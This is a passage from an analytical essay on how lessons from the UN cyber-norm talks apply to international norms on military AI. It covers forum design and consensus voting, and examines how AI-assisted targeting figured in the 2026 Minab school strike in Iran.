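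The United States supported the 2024 resolution and opposed the 2025 one, whose main practical step was three days of talks. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime". The United States was objecting to the UN's role without denying that the law of war applies to AI, so the basic agreement appears to have survived the change in its vote. The dispute over what the law requires continues, as the September deletions show, so Deeks was right about both the agreement and the dispute.

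### Guardrails among allies and limits on nuclear use

At first, events supported the third prediction. The American-led Political Declaration gained considerable support among like-minded governments. But GCSP reports that Washington has since suspended its work on the declaration. Deeks had expected disagreement with adversaries to limit what states could achieve. Here, the leading ally, which the others had relied on to run the process, lost interest.

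The evidence on nuclear weapons is more mixed. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to Deeks's example, but it was a statement of principle by two leaders. It did not include Russia or rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack or pass on orders.

A year later, the Assembly's resolution demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. All of the five established nuclear powers except China voted against it. A government can oppose such a broad demand without wanting a machine to decide on a launch. The contrast supports Deeks's view that only a very narrow limit has much chance among these states. A US–Chinese alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security, proposed in September 2026, would also be narrow,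 but it would provide warnings rather than limit use.

### National policies and the demand for a UN forum

Deeks expected individual governments to set most of the norms, and American policy supports part of that prediction. The Biden administration's 2023 guidelines included human judgement and compliance with the laws of war. The Washington Post noted that they resembled clauses removed from the UN text in September 2026. The United States had therefore accepted more in its own policy than it would in Geneva.

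A government can also change its own policy without other countries' agreement. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and the new version had still not appeared in late September. Allies that treated the 2023 guidelines as a sign of where international norms were heading may have to start again.

The part of the prediction about indictments has less support. American prosecutors can charge a foreign hacker under ordinary computer crime law but have no obvious charge against a foreign officer who relied too heavily on targeting software.

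Deeks also gave little sign of expecting so many governments to want a universal forum. At the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, most states called for a new UN process open to everyone, and many favoured an open-ended working group. Several wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building or the design of responsible systems. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. The United States did not attend, and the states that did agreed on none of these proposals, though they largely agreed to keep talking.

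The First Committee approved the military AI resolution again in its autumn session. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an announcement by South Korea's government information service, lists "structured dialogue" among its topics. If this dialogue is the follow-up to the June exchanges, it would be looser than the working group many states had wanted. There is real demand for a forum, but so far it has produced meetings and resolutions, and the most specific rules are still in national policies.

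### Small groups and open ones

A large group of states can agree on principles early if the principles are general enough. The autonomous weapons group was open to every party to its convention from the start, and it agreed on eleven principles within three years. This weakens the case for starting with a small group, a lesson some people draw from the cyber talks. In those talks, the expert groups wrote the eleven norms, and the much larger working groups mostly reaffirmed them.

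A small group's membership matters more than its size. The cyber expert group that accepted international law in 2013 had only 15 members, but they included the United States, Russia and China. The REAIM summits began without Russia, which was not invited because it had invaded Ukraine. In June 2026 Russia called the summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions. That criticism is self-serving, but it shows why governments are less likely to accept a text their rivals wrote among themselves than one they helped to write.

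Open membership does not give every government an equal say either. According to the Post's sources, the United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts to the closing talks in September 2026, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. The talks took place in private with the cameras off, and smaller delegations struggled to respond to changes as they came. One source called the process "a death of a thousand cuts". A deadline for new amendments would have helped those delegations more than another seat in the talks.

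### Consensus and voting

GCSP suggests that a promise to decide by consensus could make the United States and Russia more willing to join a UN process on military AI, because they could block any outcome they found unacceptable. The cyber talks offer some support for this, since governments that had voted against creating a working group still took part in it.

However, the United States stayed away from the June exchanges, which could not adopt anything. A veto is unlikely to attract a government that rejects the UN's role. GCSP thinks it almost certain that the current administration would not take part in such a process. A consensus rule would therefore give Russia a veto without bringing in the United States, at least for now.

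Russia is more likely to take part, if only to protect its interests. It says it does not object to a dialogue as long as the dialogue is inclusive, works by consensus and involves all the major powers. Taken literally, the last condition would let the United States block the dialogue by declining to take part.

Majority voting avoids these obstacles but produces a weaker kind of result. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and its later *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* record overwhelming support for that text, but the votes did not persuade the main opponents to accept binding rules in November. The text that 128 states adopted by consensus in September is weaker than most of them wanted. The United States and Russia helped write it, however, so they will find it harder to dismiss later as someone else's work.

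States created the cyber groups by majority vote and adopted their reports by consensus, and a similar arrangement would suit military AI. It works best if the chair can publish a summary when states disagree, as Gill did in 2018 and the chair of the first cyber working group did in 2021. Otherwise a single objection can leave no record of what the other states were willing to accept.

### One forum or several

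HCSS argues that several forums can reinforce one another if states coordinate them, with some setting technical standards and others handling political negotiations. Bruun and colleagues likewise see AI's spread across UN and other agendas in 2025 as recognition that the issue has many sides. GCSP is more worried about overlap and warns of fatigue after a series of UN working groups on cyber, outer space and biological weapons, which even large delegations struggled to follow properly.

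Both views fit the cyber record. Two parallel groups each reached agreement in 2021, but having both strained small missions. Military AI offers another argument for having several forums, which is that work can continue in some if it stops in one. When the United States suspended work on the Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the Assembly's resolutions continued under other sponsors.

Having several forums can also give governments a reason to wait. The First Committee votes in the autumn, before the November conference that was to decide the future of the autonomous weapons group. Sponsors of the military AI resolution had to choose between launching a working group that might compete with the autonomous weapons group and waiting a year. The autonomous weapons group now has work until 2028, so the sponsors can plan around it in 2027.

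Dividing the subject between the two bodies would reduce the overlap but not remove it. The autonomous weapons group could cover weapons, and a new body could cover other military uses of AI. But a rule on human review of targets selected by AI could belong to either, depending on whether the software fires or only recommends targets. States would have to decide early which body handles the rule, or each body could leave it to the other.

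States can also use the choice of forum as a tactic. Russia proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, a universal body that works by consensus. The United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there earlier in 2026, so the commission could meet only informally. Russia could publicly support a UN dialogue while proposing a forum where the United States would probably block it.

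### When to create a permanent forum

States negotiated on cyber for more than twenty years before they had a permanent forum, and designing it took up much of the second working group's time. One possible lesson is that military AI should get a permanent forum early, so that delegates do not have to keep negotiating the next mandate. UNIDIR's new centre provides continuity for research and informal discussion, and UNIDIR planned to launch a forum on military AI within the centre on 22 October 2026. All five established nuclear powers have helped to fund the centre, including the United States, even though it opposes UN governance of AI. As a research institute, however, UNIDIR can bring governments together but cannot adopt norms for them.

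The case for waiting is stronger for military AI because governments have not yet chosen topics, a decision rule or a role for civil society. A permanent forum created now would fix provisional choices in place, and changing them later could require the agreement of whoever benefited from them. The Global Mechanism already has this problem with its rules on admitting outside organisations.

A working group with a fixed term would avoid some of that risk, but it would lead to another argument when the term ends. If it ran until 2029, governments could also see what the autonomous weapons group produces by 2028 before deciding what a permanent body should cover.

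## Where the comparison between cyber and military AI fails

Talks on military AI have followed the cyber pattern in several respects, but the norms themselves would differ from cyber norms. They would apply mainly in war and cover how people make decisions, and breaches would leave different evidence. Some of these differences make norms easier to write or keep, and others make them harder.

### Rules for war instead of peace

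The cyber norms mostly concern peacetime operations below the threshold of war, where governments disagree about what international law forbids. Armed forces use AI in peacetime too, but they choose targets with it mainly in armed conflict, where humanitarian law already binds both sides. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that this law requires commanders to verify their targets and states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol that sets out the verification rules, but the article treats those rules as customary law that binds the country anyway.

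This makes a norm easier to write, because diplomats can start from duties that armies already accept, but it also means the norm would add less. A voluntary promise to spare civilians would be weaker than the existing law, and a government might prefer to discuss the promise rather than the law.

A norm could add most where armies make honest mistakes. On the American view, an army that strikes a school in the reasonable, good-faith belief that it is a barracks has met its duty to distinguish between civilian and military targets. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes a legal loophole for accidents, in which nobody is criminally liable unless someone acted wilfully, and victims have no remedy under international or American law. A norm on how carefully armies check their information could cover some of these cases.

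War also makes norms harder to keep. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown towards cities. An army could break a rule on AI in targeting just as easily by accident, for instance if an officer overlooked a warning on a screen.

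### Protected targets and regulated decisions

Norm (f) protects infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Most proposals on military AI instead describe how people should reach a decision, with phrases such as "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Compliance with this kind of norm is harder to check, because outsiders can see that a city has lost power but not how long an officer thought before approving a strike.

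The officer may spend little time on each decision. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender program and felt like "a stamp of approval". It also quotes the then head of the US mapping intelligence agency, who said that Maven, the software American forces use to find targets, could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a targeting team of 20 people, the size the agency head mentioned, had to review 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

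In both examples, a government could truthfully say that a human approved every strike, so a norm that required only human approval would change little. A norm could require real judgement instead, but compliance would be hard to check.

Rules on decisions also tend to be conditional. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on poison gas is simple to understand, but a rule that allows AI in targeting after "adequate" review leaves each army to decide what is adequate.

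A rule on decisions does have one advantage. A government can build it into training, orders and software before anyone is hurt.

### Known attackers and hidden software

The victim of a cyberattack can often see the damage but has to find out who caused it. Much of the evidence is on the victim's own machines, so Polish investigators could examine the controllers that attackers wrecked in December 2025. After an AI-assisted air strike, missile fragments may quickly show who fired, but the evidence about the software is on the attacker's computers. This makes norms on military AI much harder to enforce, because an accuser who can prove the strike may still be unable to prove that the attacker's use of AI broke a norm.

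Even the attacker may not know whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine-learning software had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in one of the strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that the military did not look into the targeting technology in them.

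Better records would solve part of this problem. The mapping agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for intelligence produced with AI. If armed forces kept such labels in each target's file, their own investigators could later trace what the software contributed. Outsiders would still depend on the government to release the file.

A norm would also have to specify which uses of AI it covers. In the Iran war, Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested routes and munitions, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A strike would count as AI-assisted whether an army relied on software to choose the target or only the missile.

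### Existing institutions and the missing great-power agreement

Military AI has some institutional advantages over cyber that make norms easier to develop, at least for weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can produce binding protocols, the duty to review new weapons gives armies an occasion to test AI before using it, and campaigners are pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

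The convention's protocol on blinding lasers is a helpful precedent. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. Lamberth and Scharre consider it successful so far. They explain that because the ban is based on a weapon's intended use, negotiators did not have to predict how lasers would develop.

That approach could suit some autonomous weapons, such as a drone designed to hunt people without a human decision. It suits targeting software poorly, because nobody designs such software to hit schools, and banning software designed to do so would not prevent mistakes. Software that only recommends targets may also fall outside both the convention and the duty to review weapons.

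Norms for military AI are harder to establish because the major powers did not reach an early agreement. When relations worsened, later cyber groups could defend the 2013 and 2015 texts, which they might not have been able to negotiate from scratch. The nearest equivalent for AI is the September 2026 text on autonomous weapons, which American and Russian diplomats helped to rewrite, but it does not cover other military uses of AI. According to Lamberth and Scharre, arms control often builds on earlier agreements about related technologies, so the lack of one could slow later talks too.

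### Norm (f) rewritten for AI-supported targeting

If only its subject were changed to military AI, norm (f) would say that a state should not conduct or knowingly support AI-assisted attacks that breach its obligations under international law and intentionally damage civilian buildings. This would add almost nothing to the law of war, which already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian buildings, with or without AI. The word "intentionally" would also exclude the mistakes that critics of targeting software fear most.

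A more useful version would cover the decision to attack. It might read:

> Before a state attacks a target that AI helped select, a person with the power to stop the attack should confirm from up-to-date information that the target is military and resolve any recorded warnings. The state should keep a record of what the AI contributed and publish its findings if civilians die.

This invented norm would apply to accidents because it does not require proof of intent. Negotiators would still have to argue over several terms, such as "up-to-date", which could reasonably mean weeks old for a bridge and minutes old for a moving truck. Armed forces would also object to publishing findings that might reveal how they gather intelligence, so the final clause would probably end up including a national security exception.

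### What outsiders can establish about the Minab strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 US senators cite reports of at least 175 deaths.

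Outsiders soon had good evidence of who was responsible. Munitions experts found that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the investigative group Bellingcat established that a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door the same day. The United States is the only country in the conflict known to use that missile. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to Just Security.

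Outsiders could also tell that the building was a school. It had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard's naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Satellite images showed these changes, and the school had had an online presence for years, but American intelligence still listed the building as a military target.

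The role of AI is much less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, citing officials who knew its findings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the failures in Bloomberg's account as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI.

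Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

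These accounts may all be partly true. A database may have contained an old error, the software may have passed it on, and a person may have approved the strike. Just Security suggests that software could have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". To test that, investigators would need to know what the officers saw on their screens and whether they would have checked further without the software.

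The table applies the invented norm to the public evidence.

| Part of the norm | Public evidence | What outsiders can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped to select the target | Anonymous officials' accounts | Probably, but no official finding confirms it |
| A person able to stop the attack confirmed that the target was military | The retired general David Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision | Unknown, including what that person checked |
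| The information was up to date | Satellite images and the school's online presence | It was not |
| Someone resolved recorded warnings | Leaked accounts of warnings before the strike | Probably not, if the leaks are accurate |
| The state recorded what the AI contributed | None | Unknown |
| The state published its findings | No published report | It had not by 26 November 2026 |

According to the senators' letter, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. The letter adds that analysts looked at the site several more times without anyone updating the database. It also cites an allegation that officers ignored alerts about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

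According to the same letter, investigators reportedly submitted their report in April. The senators asked for a public version. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

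Outsiders can be confident about only two parts of the norm, the age of the information and the failure to publish, and neither depends on AI. The US Air Force had no modern targeting software when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. The duty to verify targets already covers old information, whatever tools an army uses.

Outside investigators could also reach a legal judgement without access to the software. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States may have committed war crimes in Minab and in the town of Lamerd (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched "an indiscriminate attack" (Anzalone,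 2026, *UN Report*). Just Security, writing when less was known, doubted that prosecutors could prove a war crime if nobody in the targeting process knew that the building was a school. It thought a charge of neglecting a duty under American military law was more realistic. The case against officers would be stronger if they saw and dismissed the warnings, but the Pentagon holds the records that would show this.

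If the norm required the same checks for every planned strike, with or without AI, an accuser would not have to prove that AI was involved. But such a norm would be close to the existing law on precautions, so it would be worth negotiating only if it were more specific than that law. For example, it could set a maximum age for the images used to check a fixed target.

### Whether armies will want reliable systems anyway

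Some differences make norms more promising for military AI. A government that breaks norm (f) may gain something by damaging a rival's power grid, whereas an army that hits a school by mistake wastes its missiles. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. If accuracy helps armies win, following a norm on careful targeting would benefit a state whatever its rivals did, as following norm (g) does.

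Central Command's response to Minab partly supports this argument. The command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. No international norm on AI required these changes, although domestic criticism may have influenced them as much as military efficiency did.

The same response is a reason for caution about norms that simply restrict AI. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the target. Software can compare images of thousands of sites and connect databases that people search separately. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points out that AI is supposed to close the gaps the inquiry exposed. A strict limit on AI in targeting might have excluded a tool that could have found the school.

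Armies do not reliably invest in accuracy, even when they have an interest in it. Under President Biden, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and adopted a formal policy on it. Crootof says that under Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs, even though the programme was partly intended to make the military more effective.

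Armies also want speed and may accept more errors to get it. According to Pentagon data cited in Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The data are from 2024 or earlier, so the current system may be better, but the military greatly expanded its use after the 2024 strikes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that forces use such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

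Self-interest is most likely to lead armies to fix the errors they notice. Troops soon discover that software has missed a tank, but they may never learn whether a building they destroyed was empty or full of civilians unless somebody checks afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that this check mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. He added that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features" in AI tools and therefore do not get them. A norm that armies should buy such features could be useful, because they would not otherwise do so.

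### Other precedents for things that inspectors cannot count

Military AI has possible precedents besides cyber. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It finds that things without a physical form are far harder to govern, and that effective governance has mostly relied on controlling physical things. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, and efforts to contain their spread included monitoring the material needed for a bomb.

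Vermeer suggests different models for different kinds of AI. Dangerous AI that requires costly equipment might be governed like nuclear technology, while dangerous AI that is widely accessible might be governed like genetic engineering. For AI that poses little risk, Vermeer uses the internet as the model and advises caution about copying the rules on encryption. Targeting software does not fit neatly into any of these groups, since it can be costly to train but cheap to run. The study also covers only generative AI, which includes the Claude language model embedded in Maven but not Maven's older image-recognition software.

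Lamberth and Scharre agree that software is difficult to verify, but they are more interested in ways around the difficulty. They suggest four:

- Inspectors could examine the software, though a state could update it after they left.
- States could restrict features that others can see, for example by banning all small armed drones instead of only the "smart" ones.
- States could agree on visible behaviour, such as how an uncrewed warship acts near other vessels.
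- States could control the chips used to train advanced models, though this does little once a model has been trained and copied.

The second and third options could work for drones and ships but are of little use for software like Maven, which has no size or payload to limit and whose recommendations appear only on the army's own screens. That leaves inspections and chip controls, which have the weaknesses Lamberth and Scharre describe. The kind of AI reportedly involved at Minab is therefore harder to govern than many autonomous weapons, although the weapons have received most of the diplomatic attention.

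Lamberth and Scharre see the effort to limit industrial-age weapons as the closest precedent. Leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938, with modest results. Before the First World War they banned poison gas only if it was delivered by projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A norm limited to "AI-supported" targeting would invite similar evasion. Governments have not agreed on a boundary between AI and other software, so one could describe its system as ordinary data analysis.

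The two works also emphasise different reasons for compliance. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on its success, and that states mostly comply because they fear others will respond in kind. This finding is encouraging for voluntary norms in general, but a government cannot easily match a rival's restraint in using targeting software if it cannot see it. Cyber norms have a milder version of this problem, since a country can at least tell when its power has failed.

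Vermeer puts more weight on shared norms and on cooperation between governments and companies. Cooperation with companies is relevant to Minab, where some officers reportedly expected the software to catch outdated intelligence and its maker says it was not meant to. A government could specify in the contract whether the software must do this, without waiting for a rival or a UN group to agree.
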